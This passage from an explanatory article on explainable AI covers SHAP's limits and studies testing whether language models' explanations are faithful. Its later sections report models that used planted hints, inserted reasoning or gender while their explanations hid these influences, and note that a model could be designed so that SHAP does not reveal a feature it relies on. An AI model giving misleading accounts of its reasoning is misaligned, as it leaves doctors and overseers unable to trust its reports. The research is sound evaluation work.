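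Another patient was 85 years old, and age had a value of −0.273, meaning that it lowered this prediction relative to the reference. Zhang and colleagues explain that the value for age also depends on the patient's other features, so it can be negative even though the model generally associated ages above about 78 with higher risk. A doctor could misread the negative value as an error or as evidence that being 85 is protective.

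Papers can also be inconsistent about the starting point. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the average log-odds in their text but as the mean predicted risk in a caption, and these can be very different. For two patients with risks of 1% and 50%, the mean risk is 25.5%, but the average log-odds corresponds to a risk of about 9%. *Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence tools for severity prediction and symptom analysis*, a study of COVID-19 patients, describes the starting point as both the average output and the zero line. On the log-odds scale, those are the same only if the average corresponds to a risk of 50%. A final prediction below zero on that scale means a risk under 50%, but a negative bar means only that the feature lowered the prediction.

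Some researchers calculate SHAP values for the probability itself instead of the log-odds, which makes them much easier to read. *Combined predictive value of dose, MODS, and NLR for lethal risk* does this for patients poisoned with the weedkiller diquat. One patient who died had a predicted risk of 0.666, to which the dose contributed 0.419, organ failure 0.131 and a blood-cell ratio 0.115. By efficiency, subtracting these contributions from the prediction should give the starting point, which is 0.001 here. For a survivor with a predicted risk of 0.000, the contributions were −0.140, −0.072 and −0.030, which implies a starting point of 0.242. The starting points should match if both patients were compared with the same reference, so either the paper's text leaves out some contributions or the references differed.

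## What a SHAP value does not show

The flagged student gets SHAP values of 20, 20 and 20 under Model 1, and exactly the same under Model 2. In Model 2, missed lessons (A) and late work (B) earn their 40 points as soon as either is present, so whichever arrives first gets all of them:

| Orders | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B (three orders) | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B before A (three orders) | 0 | 40 | 20 |
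| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In Model 1 the points go to whichever arrives second, which gives the same averages.

Suppose the teacher persuades the student to stop missing lessons. The score falls from 70 to 30 in Model 1 and stays at 70 in Model 2. The bar of 20 is a wrong forecast of the change in both cases, and the teacher cannot tell from the chart which model the school uses.

The calculation is correct, but averaging over the orders discards the information about whether two features need each other or can replace each other. A vendor could restore some of it by also reporting what each feature adds alone, which for missed lessons is 0 points in Model 1 and 40 in Model 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving one value to a group of features instead. A single bar of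 40 for "missed lessons and late work" would be better than two bars of 20, but it would still be the same for both models.

Anyone who wants to act on a SHAP chart must first infer from it how the model would respond to a changed input, and then from the model what would happen to the student or patient.

### From the chart to the model's response

Many real systems count days of absence instead of asking a yes/no question, and then the first step can fail even with a single feature. Suppose a student has missed 10 days and scores 50. The reference data consist of two students, one with 2 missed days and a score of 20, and one with 30 missed days and a score of 80. Their average is 50, so the SHAP value for missed days is zero. All three of these models fit that description:

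| Score at | 2 days (reference) | 8 days | 10 days (the student) | 12 days | 30 days (reference) | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Flat model | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Falling model | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

Two more days of absence could raise the student's score by 10, leave it unchanged or lower it by 10. The SHAP value is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the scores at 2, 10 and 30 days.

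Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

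The theorem concerns a user who wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature changes near the case, for example whether the score rises or falls. The user sees only the attributions. Specificity is the probability that they recognise a rising model as rising, sensitivity is the probability that they recognise a falling model as falling, and both are worst cases over all the possible models. Then:

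specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When a rule for reading SHAP values is used to tell rising models from falling ones, its guaranteed rates of recognising each kind can total at most 100%. A rule that catches 90% of falling models is therefore guaranteed to catch at most 10% of rising ones. Tossing a coin without looking at the chart already reaches this limit, with 50% for each.

The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen SHAP value. The model is left unchanged near the case, and its scores further away are changed until the average gives that SHAP value. In the table, lowering the score at 30 days from 80 to 40 would change all three SHAP values from 0 to 20 without affecting anything between 8 and 12 days. Someone could therefore design a model that relies on a feature so that SHAP and similar methods do not reveal this.

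The theorem requires a feature that takes many values, so that there is a neighbourhood to ask about, and some reference cases outside that neighbourhood. The possible models must also be flexible enough for the theorem to hold. This includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. The theorem is also a worst-case result. A user who knows nothing more about the model has no guarantee of doing better than guessing, but some SHAP charts may still be informative.

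Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. For models drawn at random from a simple family of curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets and asked two practical questions: whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds noticeably to small changes in the feature. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 altered copies of the case.

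Bilodeau and colleagues report that SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Both questions are about small changes, which favours methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case. The experiments also don't include the tree-based models that many hospitals and schools use. Still, people do use SHAP charts to answer these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The zero-value models above show why that conclusion doesn't follow.

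### Running the model again

They advise deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then testing the model directly. The teacher would need to run the model only once, with missed lessons set to "no", and the result would also show which of the two models the school uses.

Questions about a range of values need more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than L times the change in a feature. The user tries n random values within a distance δ and concludes that the feature matters if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it catches a model that does respond with a probability of at least:

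1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a detection rate of 92%. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That may be practical for a developer, who can leave them running overnight, but hardly for a radiologist with a patient waiting.

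For a few named features, direct queries seem clearly better to me than any attribution chart, but a chart is often all the vendor supplies.

 

Querying the classifier directly with a changed case has the same weakness as a deletion test if the case is unlike anything in the training data, so the changed values should be ones that real students or patients have.

### From the model to causes

Even a correct forecast of the model's response can be a bad guide to action. Suppose a school gives tutoring only to struggling students. Of these, 80% would fail a course without tutoring and 60% fail with it, while 10% of the other students fail. A classifier whose only input is tutoring will learn to predict 60% for tutored students and 10% for everyone else. Its predictions are accurate. For a tutored student compared with an untutored one, tutoring has a SHAP value of +50 percentage points:

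| If the school stops the tutoring | Risk of failing |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction | falls from 60% to 10% |
| The student's actual risk | rises from 60% to 80% |

Most of the difference between tutored and untutored students comes from how the school chose whom to tutor, not from the tutoring. A teacher who reads the SHAP bar as a cause would mistake this difference for the effect of tutoring and stop it. Running the model again with the student entered as untutored would seem to confirm the decision, because the prediction falls by 50 points.

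A SHAP value does not show whether changing a feature would change the patient's outcome. Doctors treat the sickest patients most intensively, so intensive treatment appears in medical records alongside bad outcomes. In Zhang and colleagues' sepsis model, a high blood oxygen level lowered one patient's predicted risk of death. That is not evidence that giving this patient more oxygen would help, since a high level may be a sign of healthier lungs.

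Choosing between the independent and conditional versions of SHAP doesn't solve this, because both describe a model and its data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* cites two proposals, causal Shapley values and asymmetric Shapley values, that build causal knowledge into the calculation. But somebody has to supply that knowledge. In the tutoring example, they would need to know how the school selects students, which isn't in the classifier's data. A randomised trial of the tutoring would answer the question much more directly.

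### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest value

Another criticism applies even when readers only want to understand a prediction and don't plan to change anything. Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that SHAP can rank features that don't matter for a prediction above features that do.

They define relevance using sets of features that guarantee the prediction. If we fix the features in such a set at their values in this case, the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other features take. They call the set an abductive explanation if no feature can be removed without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

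*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) uses an example classifier with four features, each either 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1. In the case being explained, all four features are 0, so the output is 0.

Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees that output, because feature 1 then makes no difference. No other set does so without including these three, so feature 1 is irrelevant. With every combination of inputs equally likely as the reference, the values are:

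| Feature | Relevant? | Output if only this feature changes | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 0.172 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | −0.120 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | −0.120 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | −0.120 |

Feature 1 gets the largest SHAP value because of the classifier's outputs on other cases. The average output is 3/16 over all 16 combinations, but 6/16 over the eight where feature 1 is 0, because the classifier never outputs 1 when feature 1 is 1. Learning that feature 1 is 0 therefore raises the expected output, and SHAP attributes this rise to feature 1 even though the output for this case is 0.

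Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes/no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute value than a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest value of all in at least one case. Their counts work out to about 10% and 0.16% of individual predictions. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that such failures exist for any larger number of features, but the proof doesn't establish how common they are in classifiers trained on real data.

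Relevance depends only on whether the class is certain, so it ignores how far a risk score moves within a class. It also treats every possible input alike, including combinations that no patient could have, so a feature can count as relevant only because it would change the prediction for one impossible patient. SHAP was designed to divide up a numerical gap, so its failure on a test about guarantees is not surprising. A defender of SHAP could add that feature 1 does matter to the classifier in general, and that the dummy property requires a zero only for features that never matter.

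That defence works for someone studying the classifier. It is much weaker for a doctor who wants to know what this patient's result rests on, since changing feature 1 alone would have made no difference. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper by database researchers, calls the analogous condition very natural in their field, but it points out that deciding relevance is computationally hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that always respects relevance can be quick to compute in general.

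### Repairing the score

Huang and Marques-Silva first blamed the use of Shapley values in explainable AI. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead blame the game, the rule that assigns a value to each group of features. They keep Shapley's formula but give a group the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not, instead of using an average prediction. An irrelevant feature then always gets zero, and a relevant one always gets more than zero. In the four-feature example, feature 1 gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each.

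The repair also separates the two invented models, which ordinary SHAP cannot do. The prediction to explain is now the flag, meaning a score of 60 or more:

| | Smallest sets that guarantee the flag | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Model 2 | A and C; B and C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Fee support (C) gets a higher score in Model 2 because the flag requires it but needs only one of missed lessons and late work. The list of sets is arguably more useful to a teacher than the scores because it shows that, in Model 2, ending the absences alone would not remove the flag.

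Unlike ordinary SHAP values, the repaired values do not add up to the student's points, and they would change if the school moved its cutoff. They are also harder to compute. For one class of logical circuits, a computer can find ordinary SHAP values efficiently, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that finding the repaired ones is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known or likely to exist.

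They therefore also tried a fix that needs less computation, which runs the usual SHAP software on a changed output that records only whether the prediction stays the same. In tests on six small decision trees with 112 possible cases in total, the software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases with the original output and in none with the changed output. But all six trees had more than two classes. With only two, the change does little more than relabel them, and feature 1 in the four-feature example would still get the largest value.

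In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), the same three researchers conclude that the current software and its theory should not be used where rigour is paramount, and propose a way to estimate the repaired values. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva still call the use of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. That seems too strong a verdict on SHAP as a whole, but their examples do show that ranking features by SHAP value does not reveal what a prediction depended on.

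### Different methods, different charts

Replacing SHAP with another method often changes the explanation. When LIME fits its simple model, it gives more weight to altered versions that are close to the original case. Suppose that each altered feature divides the weight by four. The table compares this fit with SHAP and with resetting one feature at a time, for the student who scores 70:

| | Model 1: A, B, C | Model 2: A, B, C |
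|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| LIME-style fit | 32, 32, 20 | 8, 8, 20 |
| Resetting one feature | 40, 40, 20 | 0, 0, 20 |

The three methods give different answers about the same prediction, and none of the answers is an error. If the fit gave equal weight to all eight versions of the student, it would return 20, 20 and 20, as SHAP does. As it gives more weight to the versions most like the actual student, its results move closer to those of the reset.

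*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Data scientists who met such conflicts tended to settle them with rules of thumb.

The SHAP software's estimates can also differ from exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the two for classifiers simple enough to allow an exact calculation, and the two sets of values almost never put the features in the same order. So two charts can differ because their methods measure different things, or because one chart is a poor estimate. Running the same method again with more samples and reference cases helps to identify a poor estimate. It doesn't resolve a difference in what the methods measure, and neither does averaging them, since an average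 of 20, 8 and 0 doesn't measure anything a teacher would ask about.

### What SHAP does well

All three methods give fee support 20 points in both models. Both models simply add 20 points for it, whatever the student's other features, so there is nothing to disagree about. In a model that only adds up separate contributions, a feature's SHAP value in the independent version doesn't depend on the other features. The values for two students who have missed 10 and 12 days then differ by exactly what two more days would add to the score. (One value alone still doesn't show the slope, as the rising, flat and falling models demonstrate.)

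SHAP values add up exactly to the gap between the prediction and the reference, so a developer who sees an unexpectedly high score can check how much each feature contributed to it. By the dummy property, a feature that the model never uses gets exactly zero in the independent version. If a patient's record number has a SHAP value clearly larger than the sampling error, the model must be using it somewhere, and the developer has found a fault to investigate. A developer could discover the irrelevant feature in the four-feature example this way. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, since positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

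How far users can rely on a chart for more than this depends largely on whether the model is nearly additive for the cases they care about. Anyone who can run the model can check. One way is to change each feature alone, first starting from the reference case and then starting from the student. In an additive model, a feature has the same effect both times:

| | From the reference student: A, B, C | From the flagged student: A, B, C |
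|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0, 0, 20 | 40, 40, 20 |
| Model 2 | 40, 40, 20 | 0, 0, 20 |

Missed lessons and late work fail the check in both models, and fee support passes. The check takes 42 runs with 20 features. A feature that passes could still interact with others in combinations nobody tried, so it is worth testing some random combinations as well.

KernelSHAP already does much of the work needed to measure how badly its additive formula fits, so the software could report the error. For a student whose only problem is missed lessons, the formula gives 30 points, which is 20 too many under Model 1 and 20 too few under Model 2. Showing errors of that size next to a chart would warn readers not to treat the bars as separate effects.

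The check has to use the same scale as the chart. A logistic regression is exactly additive in log-odds but not in probabilities, so its bars can be reliable in log-odds and misleading in probabilities. Teachers and doctors who see only a dashboard can't run any of these checks, so the vendor, or a hospital or district analyst with access to the model, has to run them.

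## Written rationales from language models

Teachers and doctors who can't run the classifier might reasonably want a written explanation instead of a chart. Language models can now write one for almost any prediction, and it will usually read well whether or not it accurately describes how the classifier made that prediction.

### Four ways to produce a reason

Some rationales are passages selected from the input, such as a sentence in a clinical note presented as the evidence for pneumonia. Such a passage quotes the note accurately, but the classifier may have relied on other parts of it. Metzner and colleagues' pathology classifier did almost as well without the passages experts had chosen. Developers can build a classifier that receives only the selected passage. The rest of the note can then affect the prediction only through the component that selects the passage, which processes the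 whole note.

A doctor can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model writes this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. It may still be accurate if the model has some access to what determined the answer. Otherwise, the model may write what people usually say about such cases.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid Einstein, and the answers reliably changed. When then asked to explain their answers, most models seldom mentioned the inserted reasoning, and they almost never did when it was blatantly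 improper. An explanation written after the answer can therefore omit reasoning that affected it.

Finally, a language model can put another method's output into prose, for example by turning a patient's SHAP values into a paragraph for a doctor. The paragraph is not a self-explanation, because the language model didn't make the prediction and may have no information about the classifier except those values.

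### A convincing sentence about the flagged student

Suppose the school runs Model 2, and the software shows the teacher this rationale: "Flagged for missed lessons and late work." The student does have both problems, and most teachers would accept them as good reasons. The model can be run again to check:

| Change to the student's record | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| No missed lessons | 70 | stays |
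| No late work | 70 | stays |
| Neither missed lessons nor late work | 30 | disappears |
| No fee support | 50 | disappears |

The classifier still flags the student if either one of the problems listed in the rationale is removed, but not if the fee support, which is missing from the rationale, is removed. An accurate rationale would be "Flagged because the student gets fee support and has missed lessons or handed in work late." This is clumsier, and the school might find it embarrassing.

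### Influences that models leave out

Researchers can test for such omissions by deliberately adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave an early example in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too, but justified the choice with arguments about the question rather than by citing the pattern.

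In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of a misleading explanation that involved no trick. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

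To measure this more generally, they compare two quantities for each concept in a question:

- Causal effect: how much the model's answer probabilities change when the concept takes other values. For question x and concept C, this is the average of D(P(answer | x with C changed) ‖ P(answer | x)) over the other values. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
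- Implied effect: how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and the changed versions.

The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in the question, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. A score near 1 means that the explanations mostly mention the concepts with large effects. For the convincing sentence about the flagged student, we can set a feature's effect to 1 if removing the feature clears the flag and 0 if it doesn't. The effects of missed lessons, late work and fee support are then 0, 0 and 1, while the mentions are 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is −1, the lowest possible score.

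Matton and colleagues used a separate language model to write the changed questions, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid its influence. On medical questions, some gave misleading accounts of which evidence had affected the answer. The automatic edits can produce impossible patients. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the method to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent cases.

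Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that models that reason before they answer often used planted hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a similar test on 12 openly available models, using misleading hints such as a professor's supposed opinion. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint. In more than half, the final answer didn't mention it. This matters for clinical software, which may well show doctors only the final answer.

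Young found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 94.7% of cases for one model, Step-3.5-Flash, and 19.6% for another, Qwen3.5-27B. The type of hint also mattered, but its effect depends on what researchers count. In Young's study, the professor's opinion was the hint that models most often mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer, at 58.8% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), by contrast, found that reasoning was less faithful when hints applied social pressure than when they involved breaking rules. Mentioning a hint is a fairly low standard, since a model can mention one without identifying it as the reason for its answer.

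*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study from 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally. The model used parallel paths, with one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation did not match the internal computation, but it would still help an observer predict the model's answers to other sums.

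### Removing the concepts a model cites

Hints and swapped genders reveal influences that explanations omit. It is also possible to test the reasons a model does give. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam benchmark and had them list the key clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again:

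score = cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer / all cited concepts

On average, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Wrong answers scored higher in all six models, although the difference for OpenBioLLM could easily be due to chance. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

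Redundant evidence could produce the same pattern, as it does when someone tests Model 2 one feature at a time. Suppose a question describes a patient with crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack, and raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage). A model answers "heart attack" and cites all three. Deleting any one leaves two strong signs, so the answer stays the same and the score is 0, even if the model used all three as a cardiologist would.

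Redundancy may also explain much of the gap in scores between correct and wrong answers. When all the clues in a question support the same answer, the question is easy to get right, and deleting one clue is unlikely to change the model's answer. On difficult questions, the model may be nearly split between two diagnoses, and almost any edit could change its answer. The study's other results fit this explanation. Scores were higher on hard questions, though there were only 23 of them, and lower where a model gave the same answer every time (a rank correlation of −0.466). The low score for correct answers is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts.

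Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues may remain after a deletion and propose deleting several concepts at once in future work. A useful version would delete all the cited concepts together and compare the result with deleting the same number of uncited ones. If deleting the cited concepts changed the answer much more often, they would matter as a group.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason. Bolla and colleagues reworded each question without changing its clinical content, and also repeated the original question ten times. Here are their results as rates of change:

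| Model | Deleting a cited concept changed the answer | Rewording changed the answer | Repeats that gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept the model had labeled important. The comparison is rough because rewording alters the whole text and a deletion only a small part of it. But some of the 23.3% probably reflects unstable answers, in which case even fewer deletions had a real effect.

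In the paper's main worked example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts. Three of the five changed its answer when deleted, giving a score of 0.60. Two of those three were the syndrome itself and underactive parathyroid glands. The paper lists neither among the baby's findings, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted in those two cases. One of three rewordings of the question also changed the model's answer.

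A similar problem affects the warning about agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model appeared on both lists. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only about 3% to 13%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how each one words or chooses its list on a particular run, rather than from different reasons for the answer. A hospital that uses a second model as a check should still not treat agreement on the answer as agreement on the reasons.

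### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no predictions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. In most datasets, the second case in a pair is a real record that differs from the first in one or two features. Using real records avoids the impossible patient profiles that artificial edits can create.

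Five other language models acted as observers and predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers correctly predict 70% of the model's answers without explanations and 80% with them. The explanations provide 10 of the 30 percentage points needed to reach perfect prediction, so the NSG is 0.33. A value of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

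The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. The conclusion was the same when observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users.

No explanation could have let an observer predict every answer, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same case. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimate that an observer who knew its most likely answer to every case would reach an NSG of 77.8%. Its actual NSG was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

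Explanations might help observers simply by pointing out what usually matters in such cases. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, and the replacements achieved roughly 90% of the gain. The difference is some sign of self-knowledge, as the researchers argue, but most of the benefit was available from a model that had no information about the tested model except its answer.

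Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to drive on again.

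When models in this study predicted income, changes to a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes to sex, race or age did not. For breast cancer, changes to radiation therapy had the largest effect, making misleading explanations 1.83 times as likely. Hidden social bias wasn't the usual cause of misleading explanations in the study. The models seem to have been poor at describing how they used ordinary features.

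### How both results can hold

The 23.3% and the 11% to 37% measure different things, so an explanation can score badly on one measure and well on the other. Bolla and colleagues test whether each cited concept was necessary by itself, while NSG measures how much the whole explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with similar cases.

For example, the flagged student under Model 2 differs from six other students in one or two of the three features. Without an explanation, an observer might guess that the school flags any student with at least two of the features. An observer who reads the convincing sentence would expect a flag only for students who both miss lessons and hand in work late. An observer who reads the accurate sentence would know the exact rule.

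| Rationale | Cited features whose removal lifts the flag | Correct predictions for the six students | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | – |
| "Missed lessons and late work" | 0 of 2 | 3 | −2 |
| "Fee support, and missed lessons or late work" | 1 of 3 | 6 | 1 |

The accurate sentence scores only 33% on the deletion measure but has a perfect NSG. The convincing sentence fails on both measures, and its NSG is also worse because it omits fee support. The deletion measure can't detect omissions because it covers only the features a sentence cites.

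The studies also used different material. Exam questions are long stories with many, often redundant, clues and five possible answers. The cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are short lists of features with two possible answers, and the comparison cases include a mix of outcomes, so a small change is more likely to affect the answer. The results for short records may not apply to long clinical notes.

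Neither study shows that explanations are good enough to rely on for an individual patient. In the NSG study, nearly two thirds of the gap remained even with the best model's explanations. The observers were language models, and doctors might draw different conclusions from the same text.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A doctor could ask for a counterfactual instead of a reason. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 whom a model classifies as at high risk of heart disease. The counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted low risk if his pressure had been 110. This claim is unusually easy to test because anyone with access to the model can enter the new value in a fresh session.

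For the claim to be informative, the change should also be about as small as possible. If 130 would have been enough, 110 exaggerates what the patient would need. Mayne and colleagues used three small datasets on income, house prices and heart disease, and had seven models make a prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would work in each case.

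When researchers asked for a counterfactual without asking for the smallest change, the models usually gave one that worked but changed the input far more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always changed its prediction. But when asked to describe a house it would price at over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

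Random variation doesn't explain most of these failures. For one model, 91.4% of the counterfactuals that failed also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought from a DeepSeek model and found that it never explicitly tried to predict its own behaviour, but treated the task as a question about somebody else's classifier. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

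Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to change film reviews and short pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the model's own classification. Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with a model's general ability, but their models were all fairly large, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues included some very small ones. Film reviews are also easier, since replacing "terrible" with "great" is an obvious change. The newer study measured how close the edit was to the original text but did not check whether a smaller one would have worked.

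A prompt can make a model's explanations more plausible but less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key reason first and then edit it, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the models' predictions less reliably.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set a harder task using 150 medical exam questions and the six models from the deletion study. Each model had to make a small, realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct. Of 900 attempts, 228 succeeded. In 385 of the failures, the model's answer didn't change. For example, GPT-4o-mini changed a patient with signs of Crohn's disease from a man to a woman but still gave the same answer. Another 175 attempts changed too much, and most of the remaining failures restated the target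 answer.

The 25% success rate probably understates how well the models would do in practice. The target was the first option that differed from the original answer, and for some questions there may be no small change that produces that answer. A doctor would more often ask what would have changed the answer to any other option. No clinicians took part in the study, and GPT-4o-mini rated the plausibility of most attempts, including its own.

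The models ranked differently on the two tests. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score when researchers deleted the concepts it cited, at 33%, but the lowest success rate with counterfactuals, at 10%. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored a middling 23% on deletions and had the highest success rate with counterfactuals, at 63%. A hospital that wants the model with the most faithful explanations would therefore have to decide which kind of explanation it will use.

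### Putting SHAP values into words

Prose based on SHAP values can be wrong because the values misrepresent the classifier or because the text misrepresents the values. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured these two errors separately. His classifier estimates whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It uses age and other personal details, memory and thinking tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in the disease), spinal fluid and a genetic test.

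Many patients lack some of these results. For 307 patients who had all of them, Kamalov hid the results of the four expensive tests in every possible combination and calculated SHAP values from the remaining data. He then restored the hidden results to see how the prediction actually changed.

The step from classifier to SHAP values failed because SHAP gave credit to tests whose results the classifier had never received. The software has to fill in a missing PET scan result, for example with the average, and SHAP treats this substitute like any other input. Kamalov calls the credit phantom attribution. If a patient's values are +12 for memory tests, +5 for MRI and +3 for a PET scan the patient never had, the phantom share is 3/20, or 15%. Across five methods of handling missing tests, the average phantom share was 12% to 23%, rising to 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing. Dementia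 predictions were about equally accurate with all five methods, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

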